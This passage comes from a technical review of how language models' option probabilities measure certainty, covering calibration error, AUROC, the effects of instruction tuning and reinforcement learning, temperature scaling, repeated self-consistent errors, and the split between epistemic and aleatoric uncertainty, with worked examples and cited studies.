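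Reading the letter's probability at the end of the reply has the opposite problem, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B reason through 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each, then examined the replies whose final letter differed from the most common one for that question. On 69 held-out questions, the median odds in these dissenting replies still favored the chosen letter over the next most likely letter by more than 700 million to one. Averaging the entropy over every token of a reply doesn't reveal the disagreement either, because the replies were about 600 tokens long and the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

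A researcher can instead ask for a direct answer and use its option probabilities to estimate the model's certainty in the answer it would reach by reasoning. The more reasoning changes the answer, the less reliable this estimate is. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured the change on medical questions by adding "The answer is (" before any reasoning and again after each step. Before any reasoning, the model gave the option it would eventually choose an average probability of 0.75. After distillation, which trains a model on another model's output, that average was 0.64, and the lowest average during reasoning fell from 0.69 to 0.49. The direct measurement therefore put roughly a quarter to a third of the probability on options the model did not eventually choose. Ku found that switching off reasoning lowered the accuracy of frontier models by up to 8 percentage points, so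 at least 8% of answers changed where the drop was largest.

Reasoning can also make a model repeat the same wrong answer more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares answers from Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. On a four-option science test, two wrong answers to the same question from the 8B model matched 65% of the time with reasoning off and 77% with it on. The match rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five tests. Repeated sampling is therefore more likely to make a wrong answer look certain when the model reasons. In the 8B model, higher log-probabilities for the answer went with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on.

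The certain/uncertain split can therefore misclassify answers in either direction. A model might give Peterhouse a probability of 0.55 when it has to answer immediately, but choose Peterhouse in 97 of 100 replies when it reasons first. Another might give Peterhouse 0.95 immediately, but choose King's in a third of its replies after reasoning. If the model reasons when the user objects, certainty measured from a direct answer describes behaviour the user never sees.

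### What the corrections leave

Those who defend option probabilities can reply that these are faults of particular procedures, and that each has a known remedy. This is largely right, but no single remedy covers all of them:

| Procedure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Most openings without a letter; "A" as an article | Letter and position bias; the gap between direct and reasoned answers |
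| Averaging over option orders | Letter and position bias, completely if it covers every order | First-token mismatch; the gap between direct and reasoned answers |
| Sampling full replies | First-token mismatch; reliance on a single chain of reasoning | Letter and position bias, if the order stays fixed |

Prefilling also hides refusals, because a model that would have declined to answer produces a letter instead. The researcher then records a degree of certainty about an answer the model would not have given. Sampling full replies shows how often the model refuses, and the researcher can report that share separately.

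Sampling more replies can't by itself correct for the order of the options. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 replies to each of 48 hard science questions in the original order and in two shuffled orders. The majority answer kept the same content across the orders for only 56% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and 35% with GPT-4.1 mini. In a separate run on the same questions in a fixed order, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's replies and 82% of GPT-4.1 mini's agreed with the majority.

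Shuffling the options before each sampled reply averages over their order without requiring more replies. With 100 replies in 100 random orders, the share of replies that choose Peterhouse estimates the probability of that answer, averaged over option orders and chains of reasoning. If the researcher records each order, they can also estimate how much of the variation in answers comes from the order.

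Averaging isn't always the right choice for a study of conformity, though. A user who objects to "B" is objecting to an answer the model gave with the options in one particular order. In the table above, Peterhouse had a probability of 0.83 in that conversation, which may predict whether the model will switch better than the average of 0.615 does. The average is better evidence that the model was sure of Peterhouse itself, because it doesn't depend on Peterhouse's position among the options.

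All three procedures also leave the list of options in place. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* shows that models can often pick the right answer on popular tests when they see only the options. A high probability on Peterhouse could therefore come from the four names alone. Running the test once without the question would show how much of the certainty remains.

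## Do option probabilities predict whether the answer is right?

Option probabilities from a chat model usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but they tend to be too high. Answers with a probability of 0.9 are more likely to be right than answers with 0.6, but they may be right much less than 90% of the time. The gap depends on the model, its training and the questions.

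### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a model's answers to 100 questions fall into three bins:

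| Probability | Answers | Average probability | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE of 0.13 is an average across bins. The model is well calibrated in the lowest bin but overconfident by 20 percentage points in the highest, which contains the answers that would count as certain in a study of conformity. ECEs are easier to compare within a study than between studies, because some researchers use bins of equal width and others put an equal number of answers in each bin.

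A model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, point out that when a model gives nearly every answer the same probability, the ECE mostly reflects how many answers it gets right. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.98 has an AUROC of 0.5 whether it is right 96% or 60% of the time, but its ECE is 0.02 in the first case and 0.38 in the second.

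### Too high, but still informative

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured calibration and discrimination for 14 chat models. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions and two prompt phrasings, almost 600,000 prompts in total. For each reply, they recorded the answer letter's probability over the whole vocabulary, without rescaling it to the answer options.

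Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models. Discrimination did improve with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83. These are the averages for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
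| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral were about equally accurate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities were much more useful for identifying its errors. A model's accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how well its probabilities rank its answers. The AUROC also varied with the questions. Averaged over all the models, it was 0.719 on a set of science questions but 0.579 on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. Wrong answers on WinoGrande were unusually hard to identify from the probabilities, even though the questions weren't unusually difficult. The models got 59.3% of them right, compared with 54.4% on MMLU.

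Newer models show a similar range when they answer without reasoning. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B on difficult trivia and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The AUROC of the option probabilities ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. When the models stated their confidence as a number or a label, the AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.68.

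On medical questions, how well the top probability predicted a right answer varied by model and language. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.736 in English and 0.648 in Arabic for a Qwen model. For Jais, a model built for both languages, the AUROC was 0.615 in English and 0.595 in Arabic. The English and Arabic questions came from different tests, so language may not be the only cause of the difference. The margin between the two most likely options did slightly worse than the top probability in all four cases.

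Option probabilities may predict correctness partly because they tend to be higher on easier questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examined the average certainty of the tokens in reasoning models' replies. In all 60 combinations of model, test and measure, certainty separated right from wrong replies better across different questions than among replies to the same question, although the difference was statistically clear in only 34. Option probabilities are a different measure, but the result suggests that a high probability may indicate an easy question more than a correct answer.

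### How training changes the probabilities

A base model has only learned to predict text. Companies turn it into a chat model by instruction tuning, which trains it on example requests and replies, and often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Plaut and colleagues write that Kadavath's team also looked briefly at one fine-tuned model and found it badly calibrated. Papers usually cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 for the claim that tuning and human feedback harm calibration even as accuracy improves, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) does.

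Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why predicting text should produce calibrated probabilities. Suppose B is the right answer to 60% of a group of questions and D to the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. Base training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If the model gives B 0.7 and D 0.3, its average penalty is 0.696. Giving B 0.6 and D 0.4 reduces the penalty to 0.673, the lowest possible. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training will probably make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer.

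If the reward is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers B with probability p has an expected reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, on the same questions. This is highest when p is 1, so the best policy is to answer B every time, even though B is wrong on 40% of the questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes the related criticism that such a reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a confident correct answer, and proposes adding a reward for calibration.

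Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation on three versions of Mistral 7B, estimating confidence from repeated answers to open questions. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were reasonably well calibrated, but a version trained further to favor preferred replies over rejected ones was significantly worse. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), however, found that fine-tuning on example replies made models overconfident on MMLU, regardless of the examples used. The two results may be compatible, because the explanation predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data, and chat examples may include little that resembles MMLU.

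Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU. The tuned models answered in their usual chat format:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
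| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The tuning itself raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. The tuned Gemma 3 4B's ECE is as large as the share of questions it got wrong, as we would expect if it gave almost every chosen answer a probability near 1.

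Müller and colleagues saw this pattern directly in many of the tuned models they tested. They call it polarization, meaning that nearly all the probability falls on one letter, whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception, but *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found the option probabilities of tuned Mistral and Llama 2 models so misleading that it calls them "anti-calibrated", although those of most other models were well calibrated. Results for one version of a model are therefore weak evidence about another version from the same company.

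Reasoning models differ as well. Müller and colleagues read the letter probabilities after the reasoning. Magistral and gpt-oss put nearly all the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models kept some on other letters and were often at least as well calibrated as base models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models also tended to weigh several options in their reasoning. Müller and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, but the companies don't disclose enough about their training to test this.

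Reinforcement learning can worsen both calibration and discrimination. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a common reinforcement learning method. Afterwards, the model gave higher probabilities to both its right and wrong responses, and the gap between the two had narrowed. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that rewarding correct answers made models overconfident in wrong ones. They show that the changes that increase accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, but training the two separately improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The damage therefore comes from current training methods, and models may be able to gain reasoning ability without it.

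Recent commercial models can have fairly small calibration errors. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an ECE on rheumatology questions of 0.113 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.074 for GPT-6 Sol reasoning at medium effort. Sol's figure can't come from log-probabilities, since OpenAI doesn't provide them when reasoning is on, so it is weak evidence about the option probabilities that other studies use.

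### Temperature scaling

Researchers can correct some of the overconfidence by temperature scaling, which means choosing the softmax temperature so that the probabilities match the model's accuracy. They record the model's logits on a separate set of questions with known answers, find the temperature that gives the smallest error, and use it on the questions they want to study. Kumaran fitted a separate temperature for each model and test by minimising the ECE on 500 or 1,000 held-out questions. Others minimise the logarithmic penalty used in base training. The temperature of 3.3 in the earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues came from a fit of this kind.

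Suppose the held-out questions have two options each and fall into three equal groups by the gap between the two logits:

| Gap in logits | Share right | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 2 | At T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The ECE falls from 0.23 at a temperature of 1 to 0.13 at 2 and almost zero at 4. The model's logits were in the right order but too far apart, and dividing them by 4 brings them closer together. Temperature scaling rarely works this well on real data, because one temperature has to correct every level of confidence.

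Temperature scaling keeps each question's options in the same order, so it can't change the model's preferred answer or its accuracy. A model that prefers King's College to Peterhouse will still prefer it after scaling, though perhaps with less confidence. With more than two options, scaling can change how questions rank by certainty, but usually not by much.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) gives an extreme example from a task in which GPT-4.1 had to place images. Its average probability was 0.973, but only 53% of its 554 placements were right. Scaling with a fitted temperature of 16.5 lowered the average probability to 0.531 and the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. The AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.623, a change small enough to be due to chance. After scaling, the average probability was almost equal to the accuracy, so the remaining ECE came from probabilities that were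 too high at some levels and too low at others.

Probabilities near 1 can still differ in useful ways. With two options, 0.99 corresponds to a logit gap of 4.6 and 0.9999 to a gap of 9.2. GPT-4.1's probabilities for its placements averaged 0.973, yet their AUROC was well above chance. Müller and colleagues argue that temperature scaling can't repair a polarized model because its probabilities no longer contain the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. This is true if the information is gone, but a researcher should check the AUROC before giving up on a model whose probabilities all look alike, and should keep enough decimal places to compute it.

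A temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another. In the table above, the model was right 73% of the time when the gap was 4. On easier questions, it might be right 95% of the time at the same gap, and a temperature of 4 would then make it underconfident by 22 points. Müller and colleagues found much larger calibration errors on graduate-level science and mathematical problems than on MMLU. Abbasli and colleagues also saw calibration get worse on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and suggest that difficulty, ambiguity and unfamiliar material all contribute. The held-out questions should therefore resemble the ones in the study as closely as possible.

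### The same wrong answer every time

In some comparisons, repeated sampling works better than reading the letter probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures of uncertainty on trivia, mathematics and programming, and two measures of agreement between sampled replies did best overall. Müller and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples was well calibrated even in tuned and reasoning models whose letter probabilities were not. But Nakkiran and colleagues estimated confidence from 50 samples and still found many tuned models overconfident on open questions. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since Müller and colleagues had models reason about each multiple-choice option separately and judge whether it was right.

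However, comparing a model's answers to the same question doesn't reveal a mistake that the model keeps repeating. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked models trivia and science questions without answer options, took each model's most likely answer, and then sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any differed.

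Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So the share of errors that agreement can't reveal grows as models improve. For example, if a small model makes 100 errors and a larger one makes 50, and 30 are self-consistent in each case, the share doubles from 30% to 60%.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well different scores separated each kind of error from right answers, using four models and both sets of questions:

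| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The collapse in the first row follows largely from the definition. If 15 samples all agree, further samples will nearly always agree too, so the entropy is about zero, and no right answer can have lower entropy. The other rows are more informative. The log-probabilities did little better than chance on self-consistent errors, even though they didn't depend on sampling. The trained classifier did better, which suggests that the model's internal states contain information about these errors that its output doesn't show.

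The low sampling temperature probably increased the number of errors that counted as self-consistent. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1 and its only alternative has 0.1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds from 9:1 to 81:1, and the chance that 15 samples all agree rises from 21% to 83%.

More samples would make the estimate of the model's output more precise, but the answer could still be wrong. If 15 samples all agree, the combined probability of every other answer could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 samples, the limit is 3%. But the samples all come from one model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the answer is right. If the training data often repeated the false claim that King's is the oldest Cambridge college, the model could pick King's 100 times out of 100. Tan and colleagues mention widespread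 misconceptions as a possible cause of such errors, but they didn't test this.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a classifier trained on another model's internal states improved detection of these errors for all four models. A researcher can therefore learn more about whether a unanimous answer reflects knowledge by asking a different model than by asking the same one again, although the two models may share a misconception.

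### What a cut-off can mean

These results support using option probabilities to rank a model's answers by how likely they are to be right, provided a test on similar questions has shown that the ranking works. They don't show that a raw probability of 0.9 corresponds to a fixed accuracy. In the rheumatology study, a model called Laya gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.716 but got 9.6% of them right. A well-calibrated base model with the same average would get about 72% right.

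Choosing a useful probability cut-off can take little data. Plaut and colleagues used just 20 questions with known answers to choose a cut-off, then let models decline to answer when the probability was below it. With one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0 because it declined 61% of the questions. When they used half of all the questions to choose the cut-off, the score was only slightly higher, at 27.6.

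Estimating the accuracy of answers above a cut-off precisely takes many answers. If 18 of 20 such answers are right, the true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. If 180 of 200 are right, the range is about 85% to 94%. A study that compares several models needs to check this accuracy for each one, because a shared cut-off of 0.9 could select answers that are right 95% of the time in one model and 70% of the time in another. That difference in accuracy could then explain why one model changes its "certain" answers more often than the other.

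## Can option probabilities show what the model does not know?

A model may split its probability evenly between two answers because it lacks the knowledge to choose between them, or because the outcome depends on chance or the question is ambiguous. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. More knowledge of the subject could reduce only the first. One model's option probabilities can't separate the two without further assumptions about the questions.

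### Three questions with the same split

Suppose a model gives each option a probability of 0.5 on three questions:

- Will the next toss of a fair coin land heads or tails?
- Is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak 16.8 or 25.3?
- Is the most common type of rock in Earth's crust granite or mafic rock?

The entropy is 1 bit in all three cases, but only the latitude question shows that the model doesn't know the answer. It could be answered by looking at a map. For the coin, 0.5 is the best answer anyone could give. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses the rock question as an example, taken from a collection of ambiguous questions. Granite is the most common rock in the continental crust, and mafic rocks dominate the oceanic crust. A model could know both facts and still split its answers, because the question doesn't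 say which crust it means.

The same uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic, depending on what information is available. For example, uncertainty about a coin toss becomes epistemic once the coin has landed, because somebody could then look up the outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models using this idea. In one simulated case, a memo describes a research paper, and the probability that reviewers will accept it is exactly 0.86. A fixed rule decides every outcome, but the memo leaves out some of the factors in the rule. The uncertainty is aleatoric for a reader who has only the memo, and epistemic for one who could ask for the missing factors. A study that uses either term therefore has to say what information it counts as available.

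### Splitting entropy into two parts

The standard way to separate the two parts needs several models that are all plausible given the training data. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) divides the total entropy like this:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

Here pₘ is the distribution that model m gives over the options, M is the number of models, and p̄ is the average of their distributions. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the models' distributions, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. It is the number of bits we would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which model was right.

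Three pairs of models with the same average give different results:

| Model 1 (A / B) | Model 2 (A / B) | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy within models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

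Finding out which model was right would give us no information about the answer in the first pair but would settle the question in the last. A researcher who saw only the average could not tell these pairs apart.

### Why one model's distribution is not enough

With a single model, the average is that model's own distribution, so the mutual information is zero. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise concludes that any agent that gives one precise distribution has zero epistemic uncertainty on this measure. Under this formula, all the entropy in a study of one model would therefore count as aleatoric, whereas some conformity studies call it epistemic.

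Sampling the model 100 times doesn't help, because all the replies come from the same distribution. If we treated each reply as a separate model that was certain of its answer, the formula would count all the entropy as epistemic for both the coin toss and the latitude.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a more general result. They define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the true distribution of answers and the model's distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two match. For any model distribution over K options, the true distribution might be the same, which makes the gap zero. It is also possible that the model's least probable option is certainly right. The gap is then at least log K, because the model gives that option a probability of at most 1/K. The model's output is identical in both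 cases, and so is any score computed from it, such as entropy or margin. When the model gives two options 0.5 each, the gap is 0 bits for the fair coin and 1 bit for the latitude.

### Ensembles, varied prompts and clarifications

Researchers have proposed several ways to get the missing information. The most direct is to compute the mutual information across an ensemble of different models. This assumes that the models disagree where knowledge is missing and only there. But two models whose training data lacked the name Ban Pa Sak may both answer 50/50, which gives a mutual information of zero. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) similarly notes that mutual information leaves out any "systematic gap" between the models' average and a separate reference distribution. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the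 estimated epistemic part can shrink as models get larger, even when training data is limited.

A substitute that takes less compute is to vary the prompt given to one model. Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that asks a question repeatedly, includes earlier answers in the prompt, and measures how much the later answers depend on them. The method treats this dependence as epistemic uncertainty. Staliūnaitė and colleagues note that this assumes context has no effect on aleatoric uncertainty. The method would be a poor choice for a study of conformity because it measures something very close to conformity itself. A model that goes along with whatever answer appears in its prompt would seem to lack knowledge, and the study would then appear to show that models lacking knowledge conform more.

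The third approach adds clarifications. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarifications of a question, appends each one to the question, and compares the answers. The rock question might become a question about the continental crust in one version and the oceanic crust in another. If the model gives granite a probability of 1 in the first version and mafic rock a probability of 1 in the second, the average entropy within versions is zero, and the method attributes the whole bit to ambiguity. The latitude question needs no clarification, so its bit remains, and the method labels it epistemic. The coin toss needs no clarification either, so the method mislabels its bit as epistemic too. The paper assumes that ambiguity in the input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, which would rule out cases like the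 coin toss.

The arithmetic is the same for clarifications as for ensembles, but the labels are reversed. Disagreement between models counts as epistemic uncertainty, while disagreement between clarified versions of a question counts as aleatoric. The labels therefore depend on what the researcher assumes changing the model or clarifying the question does.

### Chance events with known probabilities

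In "Certain but not Probable?", Toney-Wails and Wails tested whether token probabilities match the real ones when the outcome is a matter of chance. They gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play", five times each. They then repeated the prompts with a cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The table gives the average probability of the chosen answer for four of the ten:

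| Scenario | Uniform probability | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with cue | DeepSeek | DeepSeek with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.4 |

Every answer was a possible outcome, but without the cue the probabilities were too high in all ten scenarios. Both models chose heads on every coin flip. GPT-4.1's entropy on the coin flip was 0.0002 bits, while a fair coin has 1 bit. Its entropy was 3.47 bits when it was prompted to throw a dart at a map and name the country. It lacked no knowledge in either case, so the difference in entropy can't reflect a difference in knowledge. In follow-up conversations, the models could also state the correct probabilities.

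However, "Flip a coin" asks the model to produce an outcome, and "heads" is a valid answer, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would bet on heads if somebody else tossed the coin. The uniform benchmark is also doubtful for "Pick a Shakespeare play", since that prompt doesn't ask for a random choice until the cue is added. Dai and colleagues avoid both problems by asking for predictions and comparing them with exact probabilities. After seeing 25 example memos with their outcomes, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on the other two subjects, loan defaults and covert messages. The comparison measures the gap that Tomov and colleagues define, but only because the simulation supplies the true probabilities.

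### Dixon's semantic map

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) treats the probabilities of phrases as measurements that must be calibrated against a posterior, which is the set of probabilities of the possible states of the world given the evidence. The researcher must define this posterior without using the language model.

The procedure starts with a "semantic map", a list, fixed in advance, of the phrases that express each state. In Dixon's medical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording that leaves the evidence unchanged, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but both phrases mean that the patient is urgent, and their total is still 0.60. The researcher adds up the probabilities of the phrases for each state, records how much probability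 fell outside the list, and rescales the rest. A function fitted on cases with known posteriors then converts these totals into an estimate. It might turn the 0.60 into 0.51. Finally, the researcher tests the function on cases that were not used to fit it.

Dixon tried this on two small OpenAI models with simulated cases whose exact posteriors were known. On 100 new cases per model, the average error, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero for a perfect match), was 0.039 for one model and 0.037 for the other. Error ranges designed to cover 90% of new cases covered 94% and 90%. The entropy of the model's phrases had essentially no correlation with the entropy of the true posterior before calibration (−0.001), but the correlation was 0.742 after calibration. Variation between repeated measurements of the same case made up less than 2% of the squared error, so collecting more replies would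 hardly have reduced it.

The estimates were less stable when the prompt changed. When the prompt was paraphrased, they stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions lowered these rates to 70.8% and 81.3%, though the information was the same. Dixon limits the claim to the tested models, prompts and sets of states, and says that the method does not reveal an "inaccessible internal belief".

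It would also be hard to apply to a test of factual knowledge. The simulated cases have a posterior between 0 and 1 because the evidence is incomplete, so even a perfect reader would be uncertain. If asked for the oldest Cambridge college, a reader with access to the records would give Peterhouse a probability of about 1, so the target would be little more than the answer key. Calibrating to that target would estimate how often the model is right, which temperature scaling already does.

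### Exam questions with one right answer

Some researchers, including Guo and colleagues, nevertheless call the entropy of one model's answers "epistemic uncertainty". The best argument for this is that exam questions leave little room for chance or ambiguity. If each question has exactly one right answer, the true distribution has no entropy, so any entropy in the model's answers must come from the model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly assumes that its datasets are well curated and that aleatoric effects are negligible, though it notes that some ambiguity may remain.

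Tomov and colleagues show that this reasoning is sound but limited. When only one answer is right, the gap between the truth and the model's distribution is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. If the model's top option has a probability of 0.58, the right answer can't have more than that, so the gap is at least 0.79 bits. High entropy therefore guarantees a substantial gap, but low entropy doesn't guarantee a small one on a particular question, because the model may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. Low entropy makes a small gap likely only if the model has a low average error and is often confident. The defence works better for answers that a study calls uncertain than for those it calls certain.

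Tomov and colleagues also tested what happens without the assumption. They used six models and compared TriviaQA, where they took each question to have one right answer, with two sets of questions that can have several. The figures are the chance that a score correctly ranks two questions by their epistemic gap, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
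| Dependence on earlier answers in the prompt | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

Part of this collapse may come from how they estimate the true distribution, which is by counting how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, this gives 35% for "heat", 36% for "fuel" and 29% for "oxygen". A model that always answers "oxygen" would therefore have a large epistemic gap, though it may be able to name all three.

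Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, reached a similar result by grading answers as right or wrong. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. An example of the second kind is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that knows both factions could name each half the time, and would then have 1 bit of entropy because it knows more than a model that can name only one. Every type of uncertainty score they tested tracked answer quality best on the single-answer questions. On the vague questions, the three models usually picked one reading and answered with apparent confidence, so ambiguity can also make entropy too low.

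The error from ambiguity therefore depends on how common ambiguous exam questions are. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used labels from a language model to estimate that about 16% of questions are ambiguous even in TriviaQA. But entropy was only slightly higher on those questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, it separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.56, so ambiguous questions would be only somewhat over-represented among the model's uncertain answers. A list of options can also remove an ambiguity by including only one of the possible answers. Ambiguity is thus probably a modest source of error in multiple-choice exams, and researchers can reduce it by reading the high-entropy questions and removing the unclear ones.

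Sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss, because it also affects questions with one right answer. Rewording a question doesn't change what the model learned in training, but it can change the entropy, as reordering the options did in the Cambridge example. This sensitivity may often be a sign of weak knowledge, since wording should matter less when a model has learned the answer well. But it also appeared in the die roll example, where there was no answer to know. Adding the word "fair" roughly doubled the probability DeepSeek gave to its answer, from 0.3 to 0.593.

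Entropy can also be high because the model has to answer without working through the question. Guo and colleagues asked for a letter immediately, including on complex accounting questions. A model might know every rule it needed and still spread probability across the options because it couldn't do the calculation first. If the same model reliably reaches the right answer when it can reason first, the original entropy didn't show a gap in its knowledge. Guo and colleagues also count limited capability as epistemic uncertainty, but a model that succeeds with a few more lines of working has the capability too.

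## Do option probabilities express what the model believes?

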